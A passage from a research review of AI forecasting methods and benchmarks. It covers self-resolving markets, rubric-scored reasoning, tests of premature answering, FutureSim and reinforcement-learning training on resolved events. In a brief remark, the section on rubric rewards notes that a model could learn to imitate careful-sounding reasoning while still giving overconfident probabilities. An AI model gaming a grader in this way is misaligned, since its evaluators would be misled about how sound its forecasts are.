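The experiment that compared accuracy also needed questions whose answers could be checked. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock want to use reciprocal scoring for long-range scenarios, where no one can check soon whether the groups have converged on the truth. They argue that the method would be worthwhile even if it only improved planning one to five years ahead.

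### A market that settles on its last forecast

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose scoring each forecaster against someone who has more information. Participants arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and report a probability. After each report, the market closes with a small fixed probability, and the last forecast then replaces the missing outcome. If a participant moves the forecast from q₀ to q and the last forecast is r, the payment is

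r·log(q/q₀) + (1 − r)·log((1 − q)/(1 − q₀)).

Someone who moves the forecast from 0.5 to 0.7 gains 0.17 if the final forecast is 0.8 and loses 0.17 if it is 0.4. The last few participants get a flat fee instead, because the final forecaster has too little extra information to judge their forecasts fairly.

Paying people simply to agree with the next participant would encourage premature guesses, because confident agreement scores higher than hesitant agreement. A report of 0.9 scored against 0.95 earns −0.22, while a report of 0.6 scored against another 0.6 earns −0.67. If the next participant can see the report, people can therefore raise their score by exaggerating to pull that participant towards certainty. If the next participant can't see it, they can raise their score by moving their report towards the opinion that everyone started with.

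The market reduces both temptations because many other pieces of evidence are added between a participant's forecast and the last one. Suppose each participant has one clue that points to the correct answer 80% of the time. According to the paper's bound, 21 further clues are enough to keep the participant's expectation of the last forecast within 0.01 of their own belief. If the clues are right only 60% of the time, the same guarantee requires 149 further clues.

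With enough further evidence, honest reporting is an equilibrium, so a participant does best by reporting honestly if everyone else does. Everyone repeating the same number is another equilibrium, but participants earn nothing in it because nobody improves on the previous forecast.

The proof assumes that participants start from the same beliefs, update them rationally and don't mind risk. It also assumes that their clues are independent given the true outcome, which rules out shared errors. Suppose all the participants read the same false news report, and the first one moves the forecast from 0.5 to 0.95, where it stays. That participant earns 0.49 even though the event doesn't happen. They would have lost 2.30 in a market that settled on the real outcome. AI agents that search the same websites could easily make this kind of shared mistake.

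Srinivasan and colleagues don't report an experiment, and they describe the results of earlier peer-scoring schemes as mixed. The 2024 survey *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* classifies their design as closer to a sequence of peer comparisons than to a true market. The survey casts doubt on ordinary markets that settle on their own closing price, because nothing outside the market anchors the price. One set of markets on whether scientific findings would replicate settled this way because the replications took too long. The markets correctly predicted 75% of the replication outcomes, but the traders had expected real results to decide the payments, so this accuracy isn't evidence for settling on the closing price.

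### Learning while the question is open

A forecaster that returns to a question several times can learn from its earlier attempts before the answer is known. For example, it may find on Wednesday that it used the wrong statistic on Monday. *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* presents Milkyway, an agent designed to learn from such differences.

After each attempt, the system writes a note with the prediction, the reasons for and against it, where the agent looked for evidence and what remains unsettled. An editing program then compares the notes. It can store short pieces of advice about what to track, how to check evidence and when to stay uncertain, but it isn't allowed to store answers or facts about the event. The next attempt uses this advice, and the model's weights don't change. Once the question resolves, the system uses the outcome to check which advice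 to keep.

With GPT-5.4, Milkyway scored 60.85 on FutureX and 69.05 on 216 FutureWorld questions. The best competing scores were 57.55 and 66.27. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the stored advice, because the systems also differ in other ways. A smaller experiment used the same model, tools and questions throughout, and varied only the memory carried over between visits. The table shows how many points the score improved between four days and one day before resolution.

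| Model and number of questions | No memory | Free-form notes | Structured advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, 35 questions | 0.9 | 6.0 | 14.0 |
| GPT-5.4, 28 questions | 7.8 | 7.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen3.5, 28 questions | 3.7 | not run | 13.0 |
| GLM-5.1, 28 questions | 4.5 | not run | 15.5 |

Structured advice did best every time, so the improvement doesn't come only from newer evidence. But the samples are small, and the three sets of 28 questions are all from the same day.

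The paper's main example is a question about migration into China's Hebei province, for which the correct figure was 4.48. Milkyway first answered 35.20, using the wrong statistic, and on later visits answered 5.46, 5.23 and 5.24. The versions with no memory and with free-form notes both ended at about 27. Milkyway's stored advice was to stay uncertain until it found a direct reading of the right measure, and it included where to look for one. The editor needs two earlier notes, so its advice could not affect an answer until the third visit. The advice therefore can't have caused the large correction on the second visit, though it may have kept the agent on the right statistic afterward.

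Advice to stay uncertain could prevent a premature guess, and eloquence doesn't help here unless it leads to a better search. But a later forecast isn't always better. If misleading news moves a forecast from a correct 0.3 to 0.7, comparing the two could teach the agent to distrust its initial caution. The FutureX results also don't show whether Milkyway became less overconfident, because they include no probabilities.

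### Marking the reasoning

An evaluator can also score how a model arrived at its forecast, regardless of how accurate the forecast turns out to be. Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, train a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model this way. The model periodically condenses its research into a "belief state", which records its current probabilities, evidence, past searches and remaining questions. It then clears the raw search results from its working memory and continues from the summary.

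Another language model, GLM-5.2, scores each stretch of work without seeing the outcome. It grades five areas, which are the searches, the treatment of evidence, the inferences, the probabilities and the accuracy of the summary. Each area has three criteria, each worth up to 2 points, and the reward is the total divided by 30. If the model finds a serious violation, such as a made-up fact, the reward is −1 regardless of the total.

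This could discourage premature guesses, because the judge checks whether each probability has a defensible basis and whether the evidence justifies each change. But losing all six points for probabilities lowers the reward by only 0.2, while a detected fabrication lowers it from 0.8 to −1. A model might also learn to write like a careful forecaster, with several scenarios and a clear link from evidence to conclusion, and still give a probability that is too high. The judge can check a claimed fact against the search results, but it has no similar way to tell whether those results justify a probability of 0.7 or 0.85.

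The final scores suggest that the training taught the model more than presentation. The comparison below starts with the model after it had learned to use belief states but before it received any rubric rewards. PPO and GRPO, two standard training algorithms, used the same rubric here.

| Version of the model | Brier score, 229 ForecastBench questions | Brier score, 126 Polymarket questions | Correct on Polymarket |
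|---|---|---|---|
| Before rubric rewards | 0.192 | 0.162 | 77.8% |
| Rubric rewards, PPO | 0.151 | 0.147 | 77.0% |
| Rubric rewards, GRPO | 0.176 | 0.160 | 77.0% |

On Polymarket, the PPO version got one fewer question right than before but had a better Brier score. The improvement therefore came from its probabilities, which is consistent with the rubric discouraging unsupported confidence. But the test had only 126 questions, all from a single week, and GRPO produced almost no improvement on them. The market still did better, with a Brier score of 0.134.

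Chai and colleagues also looked for reasoning errors in 150 attempts by leading agents at 30 live questions. The agents picked the right outcome about as often in attempts with errors as in attempts without them. They conclude that bad reasoning can't be detected from outcomes, and use this to argue against outcome rewards, which depend on what eventually happens. The same result could mean that the errors had little effect on accuracy, in which case a rubric that penalises them wouldn't help much. With only 30 questions, it's hard to tell which explanation is right.

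The paper also proves that scoring each stretch of work gives a less noisy training signal than waiting for the outcome, without changing what the model learns on average. But the proof assumes that the rubric's scores match the expected final reward, which can be checked only on questions whose outcomes are known.

UniPat AI, a company that presents forecasts as a measure of general intelligence, uses resolved questions to choose its rubrics. Its system, Echo, scores different models' reasoning on many criteria and keeps the criteria that rank the models most nearly as real outcomes do. UniPat AI says its rubric for politics has 20 dimensions. The company can then score reasoning about an open question immediately, although the scores still depend on past outcomes.

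This ties good reasoning to accuracy, but a large search can also find rubrics that match the real results by luck. If the company tried 500 worthless rubrics on a ranking of ten models, about five would have a rank correlation of 0.75 or more with those results. A rubric chosen this way needs to be tested on models and questions that weren't used in the search.

The public evidence for Echo comes mostly from UniPat AI. In a press release, the company reported an "alignment rate" of 63.2% on political questions and 59.3% on forecasts of a week or longer (UniPat AI, 2026). Such rates are hard to interpret without the market's own record on the same questions. Machine Heart's *Echo* reports that UniPat's model led the company's leaderboard with 1034.2 points, only two points ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro.

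### Letting fixed code decide

A language-model judge may rate a well-written argument higher than a sound one. RouteCast, Manchuliantsau's proposed system for ranking business strategies, limits this risk by leaving the final calculation to fixed code. Models can suggest strategies, break them into steps and extract evidence, but they can't set the final probability.

For each step, the code takes a success rate from a reference table and multiplies it by a factor that depends on the evidence. In the published formula, this factor is between 0.5 and 1.5, so if similar steps succeed 40% of the time, the estimate must be between 20% and 60%. This limits premature confidence, because a persuasive account of why this company is different can't raise the estimate to 95%. The same limit would also prevent a 95% forecast when the evidence justified one.

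The code then combines the steps into an expected value. Suppose a plan costs $1 million to start and has a 50% chance of reaching a second step, which costs $3 million and has a 20% chance of creating a business worth $100 million. The expected value is −1 + 0.5 × (−3 + 0.2 × 100) = $7.5 million. Doubling the estimated value of the business raises the result to $17.5 million, although the plan is no more likely to succeed. In the pilot, the estimated value of the business dominated the step-by-step ranking, so a strategy could rank highly mainly because its target market was huge.

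The pilot used start-ups that joined the investor Y Combinator between 2012 and 2014, six of which succeeded and fifteen of which failed. A simpler RouteCast score, which didn't break the plans into steps, ranked the success higher in about 68 of the 90 possible pairs of one success and one failure. The step-by-step version did so in about 55, but the sample was too small to show that it was really worse.

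A language-model judge that didn't know the companies' names got about 61 pairs right, and one that did got about 68. The difference could be chance, or the second judge may have recognised some of the companies and remembered what became of them. Manchuliantsau froze the scores before adding the outcomes, but hasn't yet tested RouteCast on companies whose futures are still unknown.

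## Tests of whether models answer too early

Most of the tests described so far require an answer on a set date. Researchers testing whether a model answers too early have to let it wait, ask a question, decline or revise its answer. The experiments below give these options to models as their developers released them, before any training meant to change how early they answer.

### Answering before the details arrive

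Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split the complete instructions for 600 tasks into pieces that a user could reveal one at a time. The tasks include programming, database queries, arithmetic and summaries. In one task, the model must work out how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the hourly rate, the target and the melting rate in separate messages.

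A second model, GPT-4o-mini, simulates the user and chooses which detail to reveal next. The model under test isn't told that more details are coming. It can ask a question, discuss the problem or attempt an answer. On tasks with a single right answer, the conversation ends when the model answers correctly or the details run out. A wrong attempt therefore has no direct penalty, and the model can try again after the next message.

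Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, the average score was 39% lower when the instructions were split across several messages than when they were given complete at the start. Rewording the instructions into pieces explains little of this drop, because models given all the pieces in a single message still got about 95% of the original score. The models could often still do the tasks, but much less reliably. Over ten runs of the same task, a near-best result (the 90th percentile) fell by only 16% on average, while the gap between near-best and near-worst results more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. Scores for the two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, fell about as much as the others.

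Laban and colleagues also grouped the programming and arithmetic conversations by when the model first attempted an answer. On the other four tasks, models usually attempted one straight after the first message, so there was nothing to compare.

| Point in the conversation when the first attempt came | Average score |
|---|---|
| First fifth | 30.9 |
| Second fifth | 40.5 |
| Third fifth | 51.7 |
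| Fourth fifth | 60.4 |
| Last fifth | 64.4 |

They conclude that a model that attempts an answer early fills the gaps with assumptions, then fails to drop them when the real details arrive. The table is weaker evidence for this than it looks. The timing wasn't random, so a confusing problem might cause both an early attempt and a low score. They write that later attempts went with higher scores for every model, but DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 66.4 to 50.2 between the last two groups. The comparison may also be biased in favor of late attempts. If timing is measured relative to the actual length of each conversation, a correct first attempt always falls in the last fifth because it ends the conversation.

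In a more convincing experiment, the user repeated every detail in one final message after an ordinary split conversation. On four of the tasks, this raised GPT-4o's average score from 59.1 to 76.6. But the same model scored 90.9 when it received those details in one message with no conversation before it. It had the same information both times, so the earlier exchange lowered its score by about 14 points. Some of that loss could come from the extra text rather than the early answers. However, correct programs from split conversations were 27% longer than correct programs from complete instructions, which suggests that models keep parts of old attempts.

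### Early is not always premature

Suppose the user has given Jay's hourly rate and his target but hasn't mentioned melting. "Three hours" is a sensible answer at that point, but keeping it after the user mentions melting would be a mistake. Any number of hours given before the user states the target is a premature guess. Counting early attempts doesn't distinguish the sensible answer from the premature guess.

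*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) presents a benchmark that labels each point in a conversation as answerable or not, depending on whether the user has revealed a predefined set of necessary details. The benchmark has 423 conversations with 1,661 labelled points. In 21% of the conversations, all the details come early, so a model can't do well simply by waiting for later messages. Deciding which details are necessary was difficult. Human reviewers found that the original labels required some details that only confirmed what anyone would have assumed, and the developers had to remove those details. Even so, such a rule would count "three hours" as too early, although a model can't know that the snowballs melt.

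Starting early does no harm when later messages don't invalidate the work already done. Laban and colleagues had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translate a document that arrived two sentences at a time, and neither model did worse than when it received the whole document at once.

### The same test on newer models

Laban's team later repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found an average drop of 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. The overall improvement may be smaller than the difference between 39% and 33%, because The Decoder describes the new drop as a comparison with all the pieces in one message, while the 2025 figure of 39% compares split conversations with the original instructions. Measured against the single message, the 2025 drop was about 36%.

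Other researchers have reproduced the effect. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports a drop of at least 31% on arithmetic problems in models tested before they received the paper's own training. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) cites several studies that reduced the drop by changing a model's training or how it handles earlier messages, so the effect isn't a fixed limit of the technology.

In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), models had access to documents during split conversations. They attempted an answer in 44.2% of their replies and asked for clarification in 40.7%. These figures don't show how many attempts were premature, because some came after the user had supplied enough detail.

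### Revising after new information

A premature guess does less damage if the model corrects it later. *Not One Belief* (2026) tests whether small open models correct themselves on questions they answered wrongly both at first and after a follow-up message. The researchers then sent another message that didn't contain an answer. In the larger of two experiments, the best correction rates were 15 out of 160 for Llama-3-8B and 6 out of 61 for Qwen2.5-32B, both below 10%. When the researchers put 54 of the questions from the other experiment to Llama in a new conversation, it got only two right. It probably lacked the knowledge to answer most of them, so sticking to earlier answers may not be the main reason for the low correction rates.

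In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) built 1,613 pairs of Metaculus questions and news articles. They treated each new comment on a question as a sign that something had happened, and searched for a related article from the week before. A model rated how likely the event in the question was from 1 to 10, once without the article and once with its title and headline.

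They compared each change with the change in the Metaculus crowd's forecast. The eventual outcome would be a poor standard here, because it doesn't show how far one piece of news should have moved a forecast.

The six models had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. They matched the crowd's direction (up, down or no change) in only 21% to 35% of cases, although the abstract describes them as "often" getting the direction right. When the researchers asked only for the direction, the best model reached 49%. The average squared gap between the models' forecasts and the crowd's was about 0.02 larger after the news than before. The two largest reasoning models matched the crowd less often when given all the news so far instead of only the latest item.

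Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models react too weakly, but some of the mismatch comes from the measurements. Any movement by the crowd counts as a change, so a model that stays at 6 out of 10 is marked wrong when the crowd moves from 62% to 64%. Their published formula also converts a crowd probability of 100% into a confidence of 0.73, which makes the size of the remaining gap hard to interpret. The article they selected may not be the one that moved the crowd. The models they tested are also far weaker than the ones now used for forecasting.

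### Forecasting or staying silent

*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) tested much stronger models by replaying the news from December 24, 2025 to March 28, 2026, one day at a time. Its 330 questions, such as who will be sworn in as Nepal's new prime minister, come from Al Jazeera reports and don't list possible answers. On each simulated day, an agent can search the news published so far, submit up to five possible answers with probabilities, and revise any forecast that is still open. When a question resolves, the agent sees the correct answer and its own score.

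An agent may also leave a question blank. The score is 1 minus the sum of the squared errors over the possible answers, so a correct forecast made with full confidence earns 1, a blank earns 0, and a wrong forecast made with full confidence earns −1. Kalai and colleagues proposed a confidence threshold for deciding when to answer, but an agent here can also give an answer a low probability. If it gives probability p to a single answer that has a chance c of being right, its expected score is 2cp − p². The table shows the expected scores for an answer with a 20% chance of being right.

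| Report | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Silence | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.8 | −0.32 |

A low-confidence early forecast therefore scores better than no forecast. A forecast scores worse than none only when its stated probability is more than twice what the evidence supports. An agent that knows very little and reports low confidence should score slightly above zero, so an average well below zero is a sign of overconfidence.

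Only GPT-5.5 scored above zero on the first day, so its forecasts were already useful weeks or months before most of the events. The open-weight models, run in their recommended software, still scored below zero at the end.

GPT-5.5 never abstained, and its top answer was right on about 25% of the questions. Most of its wrong answers had a low probability, but 27.4% of them had a probability of at least 0.5, and 9.1% had at least 0.75. Even a well-calibrated forecaster makes some confident mistakes, but GPT-5.5 made too many to be well calibrated. A calibrated forecaster has at least one correct answer for every mistake made at a probability between 0.5 and 0.75, and at least three for every mistake made at 0.75 or more. To be calibrated with this many confident mistakes, GPT-5.5 would have had to be right on at least about 34% of the questions.

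Qwen3.6 Plus left 63.3% of the questions blank, so it can have been wrong on at most 36.7%. Its score was still negative, so its forecasts were worse on average than leaving those questions blank too. The blanks may not reflect good judgement about what it didn't know, because in early runs Qwen and DeepSeek V4 Pro submitted forecasts only on the first day and skipped through the remaining days, until the researchers added instructions to keep updating. GLM 5.1 forecast on every question and gave a wrong answer a probability above 0.5 only 3.7% of the time. It still did poorly, partly because it revised its forecasts less than any other model.

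The choice of questions makes these results look worse than they would on an ordinary set. Goel and colleagues removed questions that models could answer confidently from news published before July 2025, which excluded some cases where high confidence was justified. The remaining questions included 229 that none of the four best models answered correctly. The instructions also encouraged early answers by stating that earlier forecasts counted and that blanks earned nothing.

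### What agents did with the news and the results

All the models became more accurate as the simulation went on. Goel and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 in several set-ups to find out why.

| Set-up for GPT-5.5 | Accuracy | Score compared with silence |
|---|---|---|
| New articles every day, forecasts revised throughout | 24.8% | Better |
| No new articles after the first day, forecasts revised throughout | 17.9% | Worse |
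| One new forecast the day before resolution, full search | 31.2% | Better, but about the same as with daily revision |
| One new forecast the day before resolution, single search | About half of 31.2% | Much worse |

The run without new articles is the clearest example of premature confidence. The agent kept revisiting its forecasts and raised its probabilities although it had learned nothing new. By the end, it would have done better to give no forecasts. Extra time therefore helped only when the agent also received new evidence.

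The new forecasts made just before resolution were right more often than the revised ones, even though the same news was available for both. The agent's old forecasts seem to have hindered its revisions, or it may have neglected some questions while working on hundreds at once. The higher accuracy didn't improve the score, because the agent spread its probabilities badly across the possible answers.

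Another experiment tested whether agents could recover from a bad start. Each agent began with Qwen's poor initial forecasts and, as questions resolved, saw its negative scores. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro improved by similar amounts, GLM improved less and Qwen hardly changed. None got back to a score of zero in three months, even though an agent could have scored zero on every open question simply by setting its probabilities to zero.

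Agents did make some use of the results by writing down lessons from resolved questions, along with evidence and reasons for their forecasts. The three models tested without this memory all did worse. When a search found little, agents with notes often kept a cautious earlier estimate, while those without notes tended to move towards a plausible but unsupported answer. But the notes also caused mistakes, because agents sometimes treated their own earlier reasoning as established fact and became too confident.

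With better software, the models that had started below zero ended above it. This version displayed past scores more prominently, organised the agent's notes and included an instruction to change a forecast only in response to specific new evidence. These changes were made together, so the improvement can't be credited to any one of them. But the models were the same, so at least some of the overconfidence depends on how people set up the agent.

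Some of GPT-5.5's revisions were good by human standards. Its probabilities for Nepal's next prime minister moved slightly behind Polymarket's, and its Super Bowl probabilities moved ahead of them. It did much worse than the market on the Grammys and on a British by-election. These examples are too few to show whether it generally revises as well as the market does.

### Delayed results inside a test

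Results in FutureSim arrive between 8 and 94 simulated days after the start, but other conditions change along with the delay, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of delayed feedback. An agent gets two more months of news for a question that resolves in March than for one that resolves in January, and it has also seen many more results by then. Goel and colleagues ran versions without the news or without the memory, but none that delayed or withheld only the results.

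The feedback also changes only what the agent can read, including its notes. Training changes the model's weights, so a lesson can carry over to new tasks without notes. An agent that ignores a bad score in its working memory might still change its behavior if it were trained on that score, and the reverse is possible too.

A model's behaviour also doesn't show which part of its earlier training caused it. If a model responds to the first message by guessing how long Jay needs, it may have learned to do this from raters who liked quick, complete replies, from tests that gave no credit for "I don't know", or from examples in which the first message always contained everything needed to answer.

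## Training on resolved events

FutureSim only showed agents their scores, whereas training uses outcomes to change a model's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes. In nearly all the training experiments so far, the events had already happened and the researchers looked up the outcomes before training began, so training did not have to wait for them.

### How an outcome changes a model

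Most of these experiments use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model forecasts the same question several times, often four. The forecasts differ because a language model chooses its words partly at random. A program scores each forecast against the outcome and subtracts the group's average score. It then adjusts the model's weights to make the text of above-average attempts more likely and that of the others less likely. This applies to all of the reasoning as well as the final number.

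Suppose a model makes four attempts at forecasting an event whose true probability is 0.7, giving probabilities of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and the reward is the negative Brier score. The table shows how far each reward is above or below the group's average.

| Forecast | If the event happens | If it doesn't | Average, at 70% Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.115 | +0.185 | −0.025 |
| 0.6 | −0.025 | +0.075 | +0.005 |
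| 0.7 | +0.045 | −0.055 | +0.015 |
| 0.8 | +0.095 | −0.205 | +0.005 |

If an event has a 70% chance of happening, the correct forecast is 0.7. But training on that event alone favours a forecast of 0.8 over 0.7 if it happens, and 0.5 over 0.7 if it doesn't. The correct forecast scores best only on average, so researchers train on thousands of events.

Standard GRPO also divides each difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This step can badly distort a model's probabilities, and several of the experiments below leave it out.

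### Outcomes known in advance

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket. For each question, they picked a random date when it was open and gave the model news headlines from before that date. In a second set of runs, they added 100,000 questions that the company Lightning Rod Labs generated with its own software. The model saw the questions in chronological order, and only once each, because repeated passes led it to memorize the answers.

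The table gives results on 1,265 later Polymarket questions. ReMax is an alternative to GRPO that compares each reward with a learned estimate instead of the group's average.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Trained with ReMax, seven runs combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Trained with GRPO, without the division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
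| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Both trained models scored better than o1, a leading model at the end of 2024, but only the seven-run version's lead was statistically significant. Both did much worse than the market. ReMax had scored 0.199 after training on the first 10,000 questions. Its later score of 0.190 came from both training on more questions and combining seven runs, so the benefit of the extra questions alone isn't clear. This matters because three of the five authors work for Lightning Rod Labs.

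They also simulated a bet of one share on every test question. The seven-run model made $52 and o1 made $39. A forecaster can make money this way even if it is less accurate than the market, because each bet depends only on whether its forecast is above or below the price. The simulation assumes that every bet goes through at the last quoted price plus one cent.

In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (2025; the 2026 conference version is titled *Curating the Future*), Chandak, Goel and colleagues wanted questions with more than two possible answers. A model that reasons badly still has about an even chance of getting a yes-or-no question right, and when it does, training reinforces the bad reasoning. They had language models write questions from news reports, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by July 17, 2025. The models drafted 745,000 questions from about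 248,000 articles, and some 52,000 passed the checks.

More than 40% of the questions that had passed the earlier checks contained the answer in their text. When Chandak and colleagues trained a model on questions without removing these leaks, its forecasts became worse, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer in the question. When they removed the leaks, training improved its forecasts. Their 8-billion-parameter model, OpenForecaster, had a better Brier score on 302 questions from May to August 2025 than GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model about fifteen times its size.

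Chandak and colleagues say that waiting for events to resolve is too slow for training. They also found no notable difference in the model's improvement between training in order of resolution date and training in random order.

Mantic, a company that builds AI forecasters, has published a similar study with Thinking Machines Lab, *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (2026). According to Han and colleagues, Mantic trained a 120-billion-parameter model with GRPO and a Brier reward on about 10,000 resolved yes-or-no questions, and the model's results on a Metaculus benchmark improved notably. The research for each question took place before training, so the model learned to forecast from the material it was given but not to find it. Mantic too has a commercial interest in good results.

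*Future-as-Label*, published in January 2026, used far fewer questions. Turtel and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 generated questions with forecast dates from July 2024 to January 2025. They used the log score as the reward and left out the division step in GRPO. Gemini 2.5 Flash looked up the outcomes, and they discarded any question it couldn't resolve with high confidence.

On 293 Metaculus questions from February 2025 onwards, training improved the model's Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179 and its calibration error from 0.218 to 0.104. The trained model also beat a Qwen model seven times its size, which scored 0.211. But the untrained model was barely better than one that always answers 0.5. All four authors work for Lightning Rod Labs, which advertises its data-generation service on the paper's first page. The company has released the training data and the model's weights, so outsiders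 can check the result.

### Why one model learned to answer "Unknown"

Chandak and colleagues also tested how the reward affects guessing. Their model gives a short answer and a probability q that the answer is right. Under the Brier reward, which works as in FutureSim, a right answer scores 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one scores −q².

They compared this reward with one that gives a point for a right answer and ignores q, and with the sum of the two. The accuracy-only reward produced badly calibrated models whose average Brier-based score was below zero, which is worse than stating zero confidence in every answer. This was to be expected, because that reward did not encourage honest reports of confidence.

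The Brier reward alone had the opposite problem. In about 40% of samples, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence. With the combined reward, it did so in about 4% of samples, its accuracy was higher, and its Brier score was at least as good.

"Unknown" was never the best answer under the Brier reward, but choosing it lost very little reward. If the model's best guess has a 10% chance of being right and the model states that probability, the expected reward is 0.1² = 0.01, compared with 0 for "Unknown". The combined reward raises this to 0.11 without changing the best choice of q, because the extra point for a correct answer doesn't depend on q. In theory, the same behaviour is therefore best under both rewards, but the combined one gives a much stronger signal on hard questions.

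So the proper score discouraged guessing in this case, and that made the forecasts worse. A name with a stated probability of 10% is not a premature guess if the evidence supports 10%, but it misleads a reader who sees the name without the number. Chandak and colleagues suggest dealing with this after training, for example by substituting "I do not know" for any answer with a probability below 0.1. The model's user can then choose the threshold, instead of having it fixed in training.

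### A real wait, of one day

FutureWorld, the live environment that Han and colleagues built, trains a model on its forecasts a day after it makes them. Each evening, the model receives 500 questions. For each one, it must search the web at least once and then give a probability. The system stores the complete record of each attempt, including the searches and the reasoning. The next evening, the system adds a reward to each record whose outcome it can find and trains the model on those records.

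Han and colleagues trained three small models this way for eight days, with 3, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They saved a copy of each model after every day, then gave all the copies the same 500 new questions on a single day, so later copies had no advantage from fresher news. Accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved with each day of training. The paper graphs these gains but doesn't give the figures. The models also improved on a separate five-day test with multiple-choice and numerical questions, where some beat GPT-5.4 with web search.

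It isn't clear what the models learned. Their searches could turn up prediction markets, so a model might have improved by finding and repeating their prices. A model also received the worst possible reward, −1, if it failed to give a valid probability, so some of the early progress may have come from learning the required format.

The experiment also does not show that the wait itself had any effect. The training program computes the same reward from an outcome whether it arrives in a second or a day. To measure the effect of waiting, Han and colleagues would have needed a second group of models that trained on the same questions but received the outcomes immediately.

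Because of the lag, the model answers each new batch half an hour before the results of the previous batch arrive, so its attempts are always one round of training behind. If the lag were 42 days, the average wait in the question set of Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 42 batches (21,000 questions) would be waiting for outcomes at any time. The model would then go through many rounds of training between writing an attempt and receiving its result.

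GRPO partly allows for this. It compares how likely the current model is to write each word with how likely the older model was. With the settings Turtel and colleagues used in 2025, it stops strengthening a word once the current model is 20% more likely to write it. If each round of training made a word 1% more likely, the word would pass that limit after 19 rounds, and a good result that arrived after 42 rounds could not strengthen it further.

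Some evidence suggests that short lags of this kind are harmless. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) updated a simple model ten times from each batch of attempts, so the later updates used attempts from a slightly older version of the model. Its calibration was about as good as with one update per batch. But ten updates are far fewer than a model would go through in several months.

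Next-day questions, which are often about temperatures, prices or scheduled events, also let a developer test and correct a model eight times in little more than a week. If the developer had to wait 42 days for each round's results before starting the next, eight rounds would take almost a year. By then the news would have changed, and the developer might well have replaced the model.

### One outcome, several forecasts

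When outcomes are slow or expensive to collect, a researcher can try to learn more from each one. *ALPHABET* does this by scoring a model's forecasts made on several dates against the same outcome.

Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters, on 1,028 Polymarket events with 3,965 forecast dates. The events came after the model's release in July 2025, so it couldn't have memorised their outcomes. The tests used Forecast-Dojo and FutureX questions from March to May 2026. The Brier scores are again on a scale from 0 to 2.

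| Version of GLM-4.5-Air | Forecast-Dojo, Brier | Forecast-Dojo, top answer right | FutureX, Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.731 | 41.6% | 0.612 |
| Trained on one date per event | 0.668 | 47.2% | 0.540 |
| Trained on several dates | 0.626 | 50.5% | 0.528 |
| Several dates, with a notebook | 0.630 | 49.3% | 0.545 |

On Forecast-Dojo, the multi-date version did about as well as Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored 0.624, but was well behind the market and the strongest models. Carrying a notebook from one date to the next didn't help. Ye and colleagues suggest that this is because each forecast was rewarded separately, so the model got no reward for writing notes that improved later forecasts.

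On Forecast-Dojo, training on several dates helped most with early forecasts. It improved the Brier score over the single-date version by 0.072 when the event was more than 14 days from settling, 0.051 at 7 to 14 days, 0.035 at 3 to 7 days and 0.017 within three days. This is encouraging because premature guesses are most likely in early forecasts, but those forecasts also tend to have the worst scores and so have more room for improvement.

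A more serious weakness of the comparison is that the multi-date version trained on 3,965 combinations of event and date, nearly four times the single-date version's 1,028, though both made the same number of attempts per training step. A fairer test would also train a model on 3,965 different events with one date each. If that model did just as well, the benefit would come from variety rather than from repeating the same event at different dates.

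Training on the same outcome several times is legitimate. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.3 on the first date and 0.9 on the last, and the event happens. Training then rewards higher forecasts on both dates, even though 0.3 was right on the first. This evens out because the event doesn't happen in seven of every ten cases with similar evidence on the first date, and training rewards lower forecasts in those cases. However, the 3,965 forecasts share only 1,028 outcomes, so one surprising event pushes all its forecasts in the same direction. The forecasts therefore provide less information than forecasts of 3,965 separate events would.

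### How the algorithm can undo a proper score

All these experiments except those with the accuracy-only reward use scores on which an honest forecaster does best. But GRPO's final step, dividing by the standard deviation, can change which forecast is best. The table compares the average push on each forecast with and without this step, using the earlier four attempts at an event with a true probability of 0.7.

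| Forecast | Without the division | With the division |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.025 | −0.64 |
| 0.6 | +0.005 | −0.07 |
| 0.7 | +0.015 | +0.29 |
| 0.8 | +0.005 | +0.42 |

Now training favours 0.8, although 0.7 is correct. The four rewards have a standard deviation of 0.08 if the event happens and 0.15 if it doesn't. Dividing by these standard deviations multiplies the gains from being confidently right by about 13, but the penalties for overconfidence by only about 7.

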